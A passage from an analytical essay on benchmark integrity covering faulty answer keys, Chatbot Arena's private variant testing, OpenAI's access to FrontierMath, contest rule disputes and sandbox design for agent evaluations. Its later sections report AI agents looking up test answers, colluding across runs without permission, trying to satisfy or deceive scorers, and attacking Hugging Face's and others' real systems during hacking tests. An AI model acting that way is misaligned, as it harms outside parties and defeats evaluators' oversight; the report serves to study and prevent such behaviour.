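With the usual standard error, LiveCodeBench still separates the leading models well. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, remains on the border of high saturation even though its top scores are only around 79%. The researchers found that the choice of standard error changes the order of the benchmarks little (a rank correlation of 0.92) but leaves only 18% of them in the same saturation category. The comparison of public and private benchmarks is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated, but it includes only four private benchmarks.

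### Errors in the answer key

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the answer key. They can find errors when the questions and answers are public, as with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance. They gave 5,406 of the questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and looked for questions where all twelve chose the same answer and the key had a different one.

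The key was wrong in 63 of the 69 such cases, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different answer for the other. One disputed question was about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The keyed answer was that both fall, but the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the standard textbook answer.

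An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already covered 34 of the cases, so 29 of the errors were new. MMLU has been public since 2020, so publishing a key does not ensure that anyone will check it thoroughly. The method also misses many errors, since all twelve models disagreed with the key on only 34 of the 85 that MMLU-Redux had corrected in these questions. Models may make different mistakes on the others, or some may have memorised the wrong key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper behind MMLU-Redux, suggests that models that matched a wrong key may have memorised it.

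When models unanimously disagree with the answer key, that is a good reason to review the question but not enough to change the key. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), at least 36 of 37 models agreed on the same supposedly wrong answer to seven questions, and six of the seven questions turned out to be faulty. Agreement looks less reliable in medicine, where *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined questions on which eight candidate answers agreed. The shared answer was wrong for 13% to 22% of these questions on three medical tests, and for 79% on a harder one. Some of those keys may contain errors, but probably too few to explain the 79%.

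Organisers of private tests make mistakes too. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released a month later, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI deserves credit for finding and reporting the errors, but until then, anyone who relied on a FrontierMath score could look for errors only in the few public examples.

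Such errors can change what people conclude about a model. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and correct or remove the faulty ones. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The two scores cover slightly different sets of questions, but a reader who saw only the first would have thought the model failed at about half of advanced physics.

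Faulty answer keys affect rankings less than scores. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions and classed the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 125 of the questions it examined. No clinicians had checked these judgements, so the count is uncertain. Removing all 125 questions left the order of the models unchanged. When every model fails a question because its key is faulty, all scores fall equally and the order stays the same.

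### Letting outsiders check a secret test

An organiser of a private test could repeat Yue and Vance's check, but would have to send the questions to three companies. Other ways of checking the answer key expose fewer questions or expose them later.

The cheapest is to publish a sample. If a share e of all questions is faulty, a random sample of m questions contains no faulty one with probability

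(1 − e)ᵐ.

If 22% of a benchmark's questions have errors, a random sample of 12 has a 5% chance of containing none, so a clean sample of 12 rules out only error rates above about 22%. A sample of that size would have been enough to expose FrontierMath's original errors, but not those of an ordinary benchmark. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) published about 20% of its 544 questions, or roughly 109. A clean random sample of 109 would rule out error rates above 2.7%.

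The calculation fails if the organiser publishes the questions it is surest about. To prevent this, the organiser can publish an encrypted copy of the whole test in advance and let a public lottery choose which questions to decrypt. Kelly and colleagues' test consists of families of four similar questions, and publishing one question from a family would give developers useful practice for the other three. The lottery should therefore draw whole families, even though outsiders can then estimate the error rate less precisely than they could from the same number of unrelated questions.

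Trusted reviewers can find rarer errors because they see every question. They are expensive because a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. At five hours each, reviewing all 338 problems once would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. Each reviewer could also leak the questions, and readers have to trust the reviewers as well as the organiser. Review works best when the organiser names the reviewers, does not let the funder choose them, and publishes how many errors they found.

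Retiring a test exposes all of its contents, but only after the scores have served their purpose. Outsiders can then check every question and recalculate old results. Forecasting questions are easy to give up because they lose their value once the event has happened, but problems that took experts weeks to write are a serious loss. The organiser can no longer rely on the old test to evaluate later systems. Jin and colleagues report that the MLE-bench leaderboard has paused new submissions partly because agents may draw on published solutions to its old Kaggle contests.

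To keep scores comparable, the organiser should run the same systems on the old test and its successor before releasing the old one. If five systems average 60% on the old test and 52% on the new one, the new test is about eight points harder for similar systems. The estimate becomes less reliable as later systems improve, so the organiser has to repeat the comparison each time it retires a test.

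## Rule loopholes and unequal access

Even if the test questions are never made public, a ranking can mislead because contestants compete on unequal terms. One team may make more attempts than the rules allow, publish only the best of many results, or have funded the test and seen most of the answers. A rule can also be so unclear that the organiser decides what it means only after the results are in.

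### Thirty accounts for one team

The ImageNet challenge ranked software that recognises objects in photographs. Contestants could submit predictions twice a week to a server that held the correct labels. ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had made at least 200 submissions through at least 30 accounts between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015. The limit allowed fewer than 50 submissions in that time. The team made more than 40 in one five-day period in March.

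Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015). The organisers said the extra submissions mattered because a team can pick the luckiest of many nearly identical systems and can use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further.

Luck alone probably doesn't explain Baidu's lead. The test set had 100,000 images, so an error rate of 4.58% has a standard error of about 0.066 percentage points. The luckiest of 200 unrelated, equally good systems would on average beat its true error rate by 2.75 standard errors, or 0.18 points, which is less than Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. Baidu's systems were probably variations on each other, which would make the gain from luck even smaller. The gain from using test scores to guide research is much harder to estimate because nobody knows what the team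 would have built without them.

The organisers told Baidu that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' results, and asked it not to submit anything for 12 months. The request covered all the ImageNet tasks because they share some data. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for what he called a mistake. Baidu then investigated and found that he had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. The company dismissed him, and he told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules.

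The limit was loosely worded. ImageNet quoted it as "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week", and "you" could mean a person, a team or a company. Baidu's group had five members. If each member could make two submissions a week, the group's 200 submissions in total would have been within the limit, but its 40 submissions in five days would not. That reading also doesn't explain why five people used 30 accounts.

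### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Baidu's team had to evade a limit, but Chatbot Arena's operators allowed developers to test many versions of a model. The site, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a rating for each model. Developers can enter unreleased models under anonymous labels, see how they perform and publish only the version they prefer.

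In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted these anonymous models by collecting battles from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 43 in total, including the models it tested on Arena's separate ranking for image tasks.

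More variants also give a developer more data, because the developer sees a real user's prompt in each battle. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They also trained versions of one model with different shares of Arena data in the training mix. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatically graded test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

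Singh and several coauthors work at Cohere, which competes with these companies on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer battles than proprietary models. Their position as competitors gives them an interest in the result, but it also explains how they learned of the private tests.

### What the best of N variants gains

A developer gains from testing several variants even if they are all equally good. Suppose N variants have the same true rating and each measured rating has a random, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The highest measured rating then exceeds the true rating by m(N) × σ on average, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m(N) is 0.56 for two variants and 2.25 for fifty.

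The size of σ follows from how Arena calculates its ratings. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a model with rating A beats one with rating B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

For two nearly equal models, one rating point changes this probability by ln(10)/1600, or 0.00144. After n votes, the observed share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Dividing this standard error by 0.00144 gives the standard error of the rating, σ ≈ 347/√n points, if ties and errors in the opponents' ratings are ignored. This is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires, and 6.3 after 3,000.

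| Equal variants tested | Gain after 1,000 votes each | Gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

A 22-point lead makes little difference to a user, since the leading model wins only 53% of its battles, but it can matter a great deal in a crowded ranking. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena, and the copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different candidates for the final version of a larger model. The candidates received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

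Real variants usually differ in quality, so noise explains only part of the gain from picking the best one. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points, which requires a standard deviation of about 27 points in the measured ratings. If noise has a standard deviation of 11 points, as after 1,000 votes, the true ratings must have one of about 25, because variances add. Noise then causes 11²/27², or 17%, of the gain, about 8 points. The other 42 points are a real advantage with Arena's voters. A rival with equally good candidates but only one attempt would still rank lower, so most of the harm in this case comes from unequal access.

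### Arena's reply and its present rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the 50-point scenario because the researchers chose the spread of the simulated ratings. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14, so LMArena's estimate is plausible for noise alone. LMArena adds that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that the two identical copies differed by no more than chance would produce. It is right about the copies, but a developer can exploit chance differences by publishing only the higher of two scores.

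LMArena also argues that the gain disappears as new users vote. But if the votes from the private test still count, the gain shrinks only gradually. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, three fifths of the original gain remains, or about 7 of the 11 points.

The operators reply that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine that year. Singh and colleagues counted only four on the main ranking, all for their own experiments. Laboratories can't use this option if they don't know about it, which may be why the study found no academic laboratories doing so. The dispute over data is smaller than it looks. LMArena complains that the study put the share of open models at 8.8% when it is 40.9%, but the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the study's total to 38.6%.

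In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, which puzzled users because the model did not seem that good to them. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version on Arena may have differed slightly from the public one and been "optimized for conversationality". If so, more votes would only have given a more precise score to a model that the public could not use.

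Under Arena's current rules, which date from April 2026, a company that launches a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. The site also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had asked for such a list after finding that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the operators had officially retired only 47.

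Arena's rules still let a developer test several private variants, and Arena still reports their results only to the developer. Readers therefore can't tell whether a company chose its entry from two candidates or forty. If the developer releases one of the variants, Arena marks its rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, but the policy sets no minimum number of votes.

Arena also has more money at stake than it did in 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year. The customers include developers of the models it ranks, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). There is no evidence that paying affects a model's rating, but a company that depends on large developers for revenue has a reason not to limit how many variants they test.

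### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

By funding the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, OpenAI got access that other developers lacked. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its sponsor. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI disclosed the partnership at the same time but did not say what OpenAI could see.

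Epoch AI disclosed the terms of its agreement with OpenAI only afterwards, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

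There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and it had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. Unlike other developers, OpenAI could have run every intermediate version of a model on FrontierMath, with no limit on attempts, and kept the changes that helped. Baidu's team had opened 30 accounts to get the same advantage.

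Epoch AI had not independently checked the 25% when it published the statement, because it was still finalising the holdout set. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the figure was accurate, but said in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set.

A held-out set of 50 problems is a fairly weak check. If a model's true solve rate is 25% on both sets, the difference between its scores on the 250 open problems and the 50 held-out ones has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. An auditor would need a gap of more than about 13 points to rule out chance at 95% confidence. OpenAI also has the text of the held-out problems, so it could still get someone to solve them.

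Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was funding the work. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but the contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. Epoch AI accepted that it should have told them. It promised to inform future contributors about funding and access before they start, and to publish the same information from the outset.

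### External data in the Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge had an unusually well-protected test set. Contestants competed for $1 million in prizes by building software to recognise manipulated videos. Facebook, now Meta, then ran their programs on 10,000 videos that no contestant had seen. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the highest accuracy was 82.56% on the public test set and 65.18% on the hidden one. The winner had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the runner-up had ranked 37th.

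The dispute was about training data. Contestants could use outside data if it was free for every participant and they posted it on the contest forum before the deadline. The first-place team, All Faces Are Real, had used a public collection of Flickr portraits and face images from YouTube videos with a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use. Facebook rejected the winning entries of the first- and second-place teams. All Faces Are Real is seventh in the final ranking, and the $500,000 first prize went to Selim Seferbekov.

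Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020) gives both sides' reasons. According to the team, Facebook accepted that they had met the conditions for external data but said they had broken a separate rule on the documentation winners must provide. Facebook asked the team for permission from the people in the images, which the team didn't have and couldn't get because it didn't know who those people were.

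Facebook had some good reasons for its decision. A Creative Commons licence settles the uploader's copyright, but the people who appear in a video may never have consented. Facebook had paid some 3,500 consenting actors to appear in its own data, and it planned to help the winners release their code. Other teams may have avoided YouTube because they read the rules more cautiously, and they would have lost to a team that took the risk. Leakage was also possible, though Facebook did not give it as a reason. Some of the hidden test videos came from the internet, so a team that collected faces from YouTube could have accidentally trained on people who appeared in the test.

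The case against the decision is mostly about its timing. Several participants had said during the contest that the rule was ambiguous. Seferbekov, who later won, had asked on the forum about YouTube videos, and his question went unanswered for three months. The team wanted to know why Kaggle had never explained that external data also had to satisfy the stricter documentation rule. The boundary was also unclear because all five winners started from networks already trained on other images. Contestants had little recourse, since the rules limited any damages to ten dollars.

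Facebook was entitled to insist on consent, but it should have made that clear before the deadline. Answering on the forum would have taken almost no effort, and All Faces Are Real could then have trained without the images. The late ruling mattered more than the differences in skill among the top teams. *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023) found the top five scores so close that removing a few fake videos might have changed their order.

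### Rules that would close the gaps

A limit on submissions needs a definition of who counts as one entrant. The organiser can count everyone who shares code or an employer as one entrant, and require each account holder to name the entrant they belong to. Large companies with several independent teams will object, but they can ask for an exception before they submit. The organiser should also compare submissions across accounts, because it is easy to enter a false name.

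Singh and colleagues propose a public limit on private tests, such as three variants per company at a time. A company could still withdraw three variants and enter three more the next week, so the limit should cover all the variants tested before a given release. With three equally good variants and 1,000 votes each, the expected gain from noise is about 9 points.

Singh and colleagues also want every tested variant's score to be permanently public. Readers could then see how many attempts a company had made and discount its best score accordingly. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased models secret, but Arena could publish the scores on the day of release. It could also remove the noise altogether by calculating the released model's rating only from votes cast after the company had chosen it. Companies that tested more variants would still benefit from having had more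 candidates to choose from.

An organiser that takes money from a contestant should publish whether the contestant can see the questions, the solutions or both, and when it got access. This information belongs next to the score, because few readers of a leaderboard will look for a separate statement. The contract should also let the organiser disclose the arrangement at any time. Epoch AI had to wait for OpenAI's permission, which came just before OpenAI announced its record score.

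Rules on data have become more precise since 2020, though not always on the points that need it. For a later Meta contest on video similarity, DrivenData required "a valid license" for external data. That wording would not have settled the deepfake dispute, in which the team had a licence and Facebook wanted consent. *AT-ADD* (2026), the plan for a contest on detecting fake audio, is much clearer. It bans any model already trained to detect fakes and all outside audio, including recordings that contestants generate themselves. Contestants may still alter the official recordings, for example by adding noise. Because of these restrictions, the contest can't show how well a detector would do with all the data available in practice.

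No definition covers every case, so contestants also need a way to get a ruling. The organiser could require them to list their outside data weeks before the deadline, answer every question in public within a few days, and treat any source it has not objected to by a fixed date as permitted. Facebook would then have had to decide whether to allow YouTube data while teams could still retrain their models.

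Organisers can check compliance with some of these rules by running the entries themselves. In *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), contestants received the public test set only 24 hours before the end and could submit once. The organisers still could not rule out that someone had labelled the test cases by hand, so they ran the leading teams' code and trained models on a second, undisclosed test set. The ranking hardly changed, which is good evidence that no leading team had tuned its model to the public test. But a rerun would not detect the use of forbidden external training data, because a model that learned from such data may do better on new cases too. To enforce that rule, organisers have to retrain the model on the permitted data and check whether it scores similarly.

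## Answers within reach during the test, and what a sandbox can do

An organiser who runs the contestants' entries also controls what those entries can access. This matters little for a program that labels photographs, but an agent with a command line and an internet connection can search for the answers. Finding an existing answer during the test, either online or in the test environment, is called solution lookup, or solution contamination in CAISI's terminology.

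An agent with internet access may find answers during a test even when the questions are newer than its model's training data. Suppose the training data end in January, a programmer fixes a bug in March, and an evaluator turns that bug into a test task in June. The fix can't be in the training data, but the agent can download it from the project's website.

### Where agents have found answers

In late 2025, CAISI searched the transcripts of its own past tests for lookups, using an AI tool whose findings people then checked. One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking contests. In each task, the contestant has to break into or examine a piece of software to find a secret string called the flag. Many of the original contestants later published walkthroughs. OpenAI's GPT-5 used a walkthrough to solve a task in three instances, and its predecessor o3 did so in one. In one run,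 GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of a flag and submitted what it found. Because there are only 40 tasks, each one solved raises the score by 2.5 percentage points.

CAISI also ran 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and allowed internet access so that agents could install the software packages they needed. The projects had fixed the bugs in these tasks long before. In two tasks, together worth 0.4 percentage points, o3 found a newer version of the code and read how someone else had fixed the bug. The tool found no successful lookups by the other four models.

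These counts are probably too low for current models. The tool can miss cases, and the only models that succeeded on Cybench were o3 and GPT-5, which CAISI describes as more recent and more capable. GPT-5, the newer of the two, succeeded more often. CAISI never told the models not to look up walkthroughs, so the Cybench cases show a gap in the test rather than a broken rule.

An answer can also be on the test machine itself. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution that someone had accidentally included in a configuration file. Software tasks have a more general leak of this kind in the project's version history, a record of every change that programmers keep in a folder alongside the code. If an evaluator copies the current project and only resets the code to its state before the repair the agent is asked to write, that repair may still be in the folder. CAISI saw Claude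 Opus 4 open later changes, but never the repair it was supposed to write.

This leak inflated a published score for IQuest-Coder, an open coding model. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a post on a small technology blog, the developers first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. They had used outdated images (the saved file systems from which each test starts), in which the model could read future changes in the version history. In the official environment it scored 76.2%, the figure in the IQuest Coder Team's *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026).

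The difference is 26 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Some of it may be chance, since a model rarely solves exactly the same tasks twice, but it is much larger than the effect CAISI found for o3. An agent with the repair in its working folder doesn't need to search the internet for it. The developers had also removed benchmark text from their training data, but that doesn't help when the answer is on the test machine.

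### How much a web search adds

Agents built for online research are the most exposed because they search on every question. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one such agent, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of mostly medical questions. A language model then judged whether the pages the agent had opened gave the answer. On one set, where people had also labelled the cases, this judge found 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

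| Question set | Questions | Agent found the answer online | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical part) | 544 | 8% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 3% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (part) | 149 | 2% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 1% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

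MedMCQA leaks the most. Its questions come from medical entrance exams, which preparation sites and forums have copied for years. The agent usually adopted the answers it found. In one case it found the answer on the homework site Chegg, abandoned its own reasoning and gave that answer.

The effect on the score is much smaller than the leaked share. The agent scored about 85% on the MedMCQA questions where it did not find the answer. If the leaked questions were equally hard, the lookups added at most 0.24 × (1 − 0.85), or 3.6 of the 14.9 points gained by searching. On MedXpertQA, searching added 12 points although only 1% of the answers leaked. Most of the benefit of searching was therefore probably legitimate.

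Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation at 4%, for the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's 24.8% on all 149 questions and its 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches found no benchmark-related pages. A score on 77 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points, so chance could explain the whole gap. The comparison also assumes that both groups of questions are equally hard, which is doubtful because an agent searches longer on difficult questions and so has more chances to come across a benchmark page.

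More worryingly, the leaked share depends heavily on the agent. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, compared with 3% of all MedQA questions for Tongyi. If both agents could solve 90% of the questions without seeing leaked answers, the leaks would raise Gemini's score by up to 6 points and Tongyi's by up to 0.3. Rankings of such agents therefore depend partly on how well they find the answer key.

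Benchmarks that test web search cannot block the web. BrowseComp, for example, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that cooperating Claude Opus 4.6 agents had answered 86.81% of them correctly. It corrected this figure in March, in an update to its *System Card* (2026), because an improved detection method had flagged 11 questions that the agents had solved in unintended ways.

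Anthropic added the leaking sources to its blocklist, a list of pages the agents cannot open, and reran the 11 questions. The agents still solved eight, so the score fell only to 86.57%, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to 85.9%. For the best result by a single agent, Anthropic marked three flagged questions wrong without rerunning them, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Rerunning is fairer, since an agent that took a shortcut may not have needed it. But a blocklist contains only leaks that someone has already noticed, and Anthropic's first check had missed these leaks.

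### Building the sandbox

A sandbox should start from a clean image. For a software task, this means the project as it was on the day of the bug report, with everything later deleted. For *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI removes all version history after the original report, installs the necessary packages in advance and blocks the network. The reference solution and the grader belong on another machine. Before the test, the evaluator can search the finished image for the flag or for distinctive lines of the reference solution. Such a search would have found the answer in CAISI's configuration file. Evaluators should also check that their images are current. IQuest-Coder's developers used old copies of a benchmark that still had a leak already fixed in the official version.

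Network access can be off, open except for a blocklist, or closed except for an allow-list of permitted addresses. A blocklist works poorly for popular questions because nobody can list every forum and exam site that has copied them. An allow-list blocks every site not on it, including those with unknown copies, but a permitted site can still contain an answer. GitHub, for example, hosts both the documentation an agent may need and the fix it should not see. For tests of web research, the organiser could let agents search a saved collection of pages after removing copies of the benchmark. All agents would then search the same pages, but the test would no longer measure how well they handle the live web.

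Many tasks require packages that the evaluator could not predict. An internal package mirror, a copy of a public software collection, lets agents install them without reaching the internet. But a mirror with the newest versions still contains the answers to software tasks, because an agent can install the repaired version and read its source code, as o3 did. The mirror should offer only versions from before the bug report. Agents should be able to download from it but not to leave anything there that other agents can read.

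Each run should begin with a fresh copy of the image and share no folders, accounts or caches with other runs. Otherwise one agent can pass an answer to the rest. Shared information also makes the results less precise than they look. The usual standard error assumes each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but 20 attempts that all use one agent's discovery provide an amount of evidence closer to that of a single attempt.

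The strictest design is hosted scoring, in which only the contestant's code enters the sandbox. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) describes one such contest, held by the American Causal Inference Conference in 2016. Teams of statisticians had to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. They received a description of the data but not the data itself, and each entry was a single script that the organisers ran on every dataset. The organisers knew the true effects because they had simulated the treatments and outcomes. Kaggle uses a similar design in contests where teams submit a notebook, a document containing runnable code, which Kaggle runs offline on hidden cases.

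The organisers never published the contestants' code, so Perrett and colleagues could reuse the contest ten years later. They gave the original instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and had it write 20 scripts. None of the scripts used the family of methods that has consistently done best at this kind of problem, so the model was probably not recalling a winning solution.

A drawback of this design is that contestants never see the data, so they can't run their scripts on it and correct what goes wrong, as an analyst at work would. In the experiment, three of the 20 scripts crashed, and five others produced extreme errors, in two cases of more than 100 billion standard deviations. The comparison with the statisticians is fair in this respect, because they worked under the same restriction, but it measures how well a contestant writes an analysis without seeing the data, which is a narrower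 skill than data analysis.

### What an offline test leaves out

Cutting off the internet takes away resources that an agent would have in real work. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI reports that its agents used the internet most often to install packages. In hacking tests, they also read documentation and consulted a public database of factored numbers, as a human expert might. CAISI therefore now runs coding tests fully offline but allows package installation and access to specific approved sites in hacking tests.

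The choice for coding is easy to defend because the agent has the project's code and a description of the bug, and the evaluator can install the packages beforehand. However, the score no longer measures how well the agent would work with an unfamiliar library whose documentation it has to look up. In hacking tests, a complete block could make a model look less capable than it is, and CAISI wants to measure the upper limit of models' abilities under realistic conditions. An allow-list only partly solves this, because it contains only the resources the evaluator thought of, and a capable agent may have a legitimate use for others.

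Evaluators can estimate the loss by running the same tasks offline and online. Suppose an agent solves 50% of them offline and 60% online, and the transcripts show that looked-up answers account for four of the ten extra points. The best estimate of its ability with honest internet use is then 56%. The estimate requires a large test, since ten points are only four tasks on a benchmark the size of Cybench. It also depends on how many of the looked-up answers reviewers notice.

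Scores are comparable only if evaluators use the same settings. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI discovered the difference by reading their published transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a setting. Benchmark authors could prevent such differences by stating what an agent may access and which rules it must be given.

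The wording of the rules also matters. On CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a known software vulnerability, and CAISI's earlier rule forbade them to look up any additional information about it. But CAISI considered downloading the program's source code reasonable, as human researchers often do this, so a model that took the rule literally was at a disadvantage against one that ignored it. The new rule permits the source code and forbids published analyses and exploits. Clear instructions make the test fairer, but they don't stop an agent from breaking them, so the evaluator still has to check transcripts for violations.

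### Twelve hundred agents and 198 unsolved tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never intended to release on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent has to exploit a given vulnerability in a program to obtain a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install packages through an internal mirror that many runs shared. OpenAI left out the safeguards of its public products so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

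The isolation failed. The evaluation group METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission, and that about 700 of them went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took no part.

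Most of those that did were stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, so a task from this group was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. METR says that many of the agents had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the given vulnerability in the required way. The benchmark's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible.

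Difficulty was one of several causes. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded the research model for probing its environment and using tools in unintended ways, and that this behaviour had become more common as training went on. Difficulty still mattered, because an agent with an impossible task can only fail, stop or cheat, and it would have no reason to look for another way if it could solve the task early.

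Within hours, the agents had worked out from ExploitGym's public code how to calculate the correct flag for any task, so they did not need Hugging Face to get the answers. MLE-bench had a similar flaw, since anyone could recreate its test answers from a public random seed. An evaluator can avoid this by generating a new random flag for each run and keeping the secret inputs used to produce the answers off the internet.

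Many agents had the correct flag for days and kept going. They had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had exploited the intended vulnerability, but OpenAI's version did not check this. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Reports differ on why the models broke in. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that they had done it to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database. The next day, the software blogger Willison (2026) wrote that the model had done it to cheat "by stealing the answers". In August, METR and Redwood Research concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident.

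Both explanations have some support, because agents did search for existing solutions in the first days. But METR and Redwood Research's explanation fits the attack itself better, because the agents already had a way to calculate the flags, and many were confident that their task had no genuine solution that anyone could have stored. The investigators had good evidence in about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. However, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their account of the motive is more certain than their exact counts.

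Hiding the reference solutions better would not have removed the agents' motive. Believing that a strict scorer was checking for cheating did not make them work honestly either, since they looked for ways to satisfy or deceive it. One incident can't show how often this happens, but evaluators shouldn't assume that announcing a check will deter an agent as it might deter a team of people.

OpenAI has since removed the shared mirror from the environment. High-risk code now runs in separate virtual machines with two independent layers of network control, so a failure in one layer does not open a path to the outside. OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in the barriers. In general, a sandbox includes every service the agent can contact, even one that only delivers packages.

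Instructions may help as well. OpenAI later measured how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task, and found that the rate can fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. The result is preliminary and doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. But a rule naming the permitted targets is easy to add, and the test can still measure every skill it is meant to measure.

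In the same month, agents in a hacking test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on for the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task look unsolvable by permitted means, but in others the agents acted this way despite having the instructions they needed.

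### Tasks that nobody can solve

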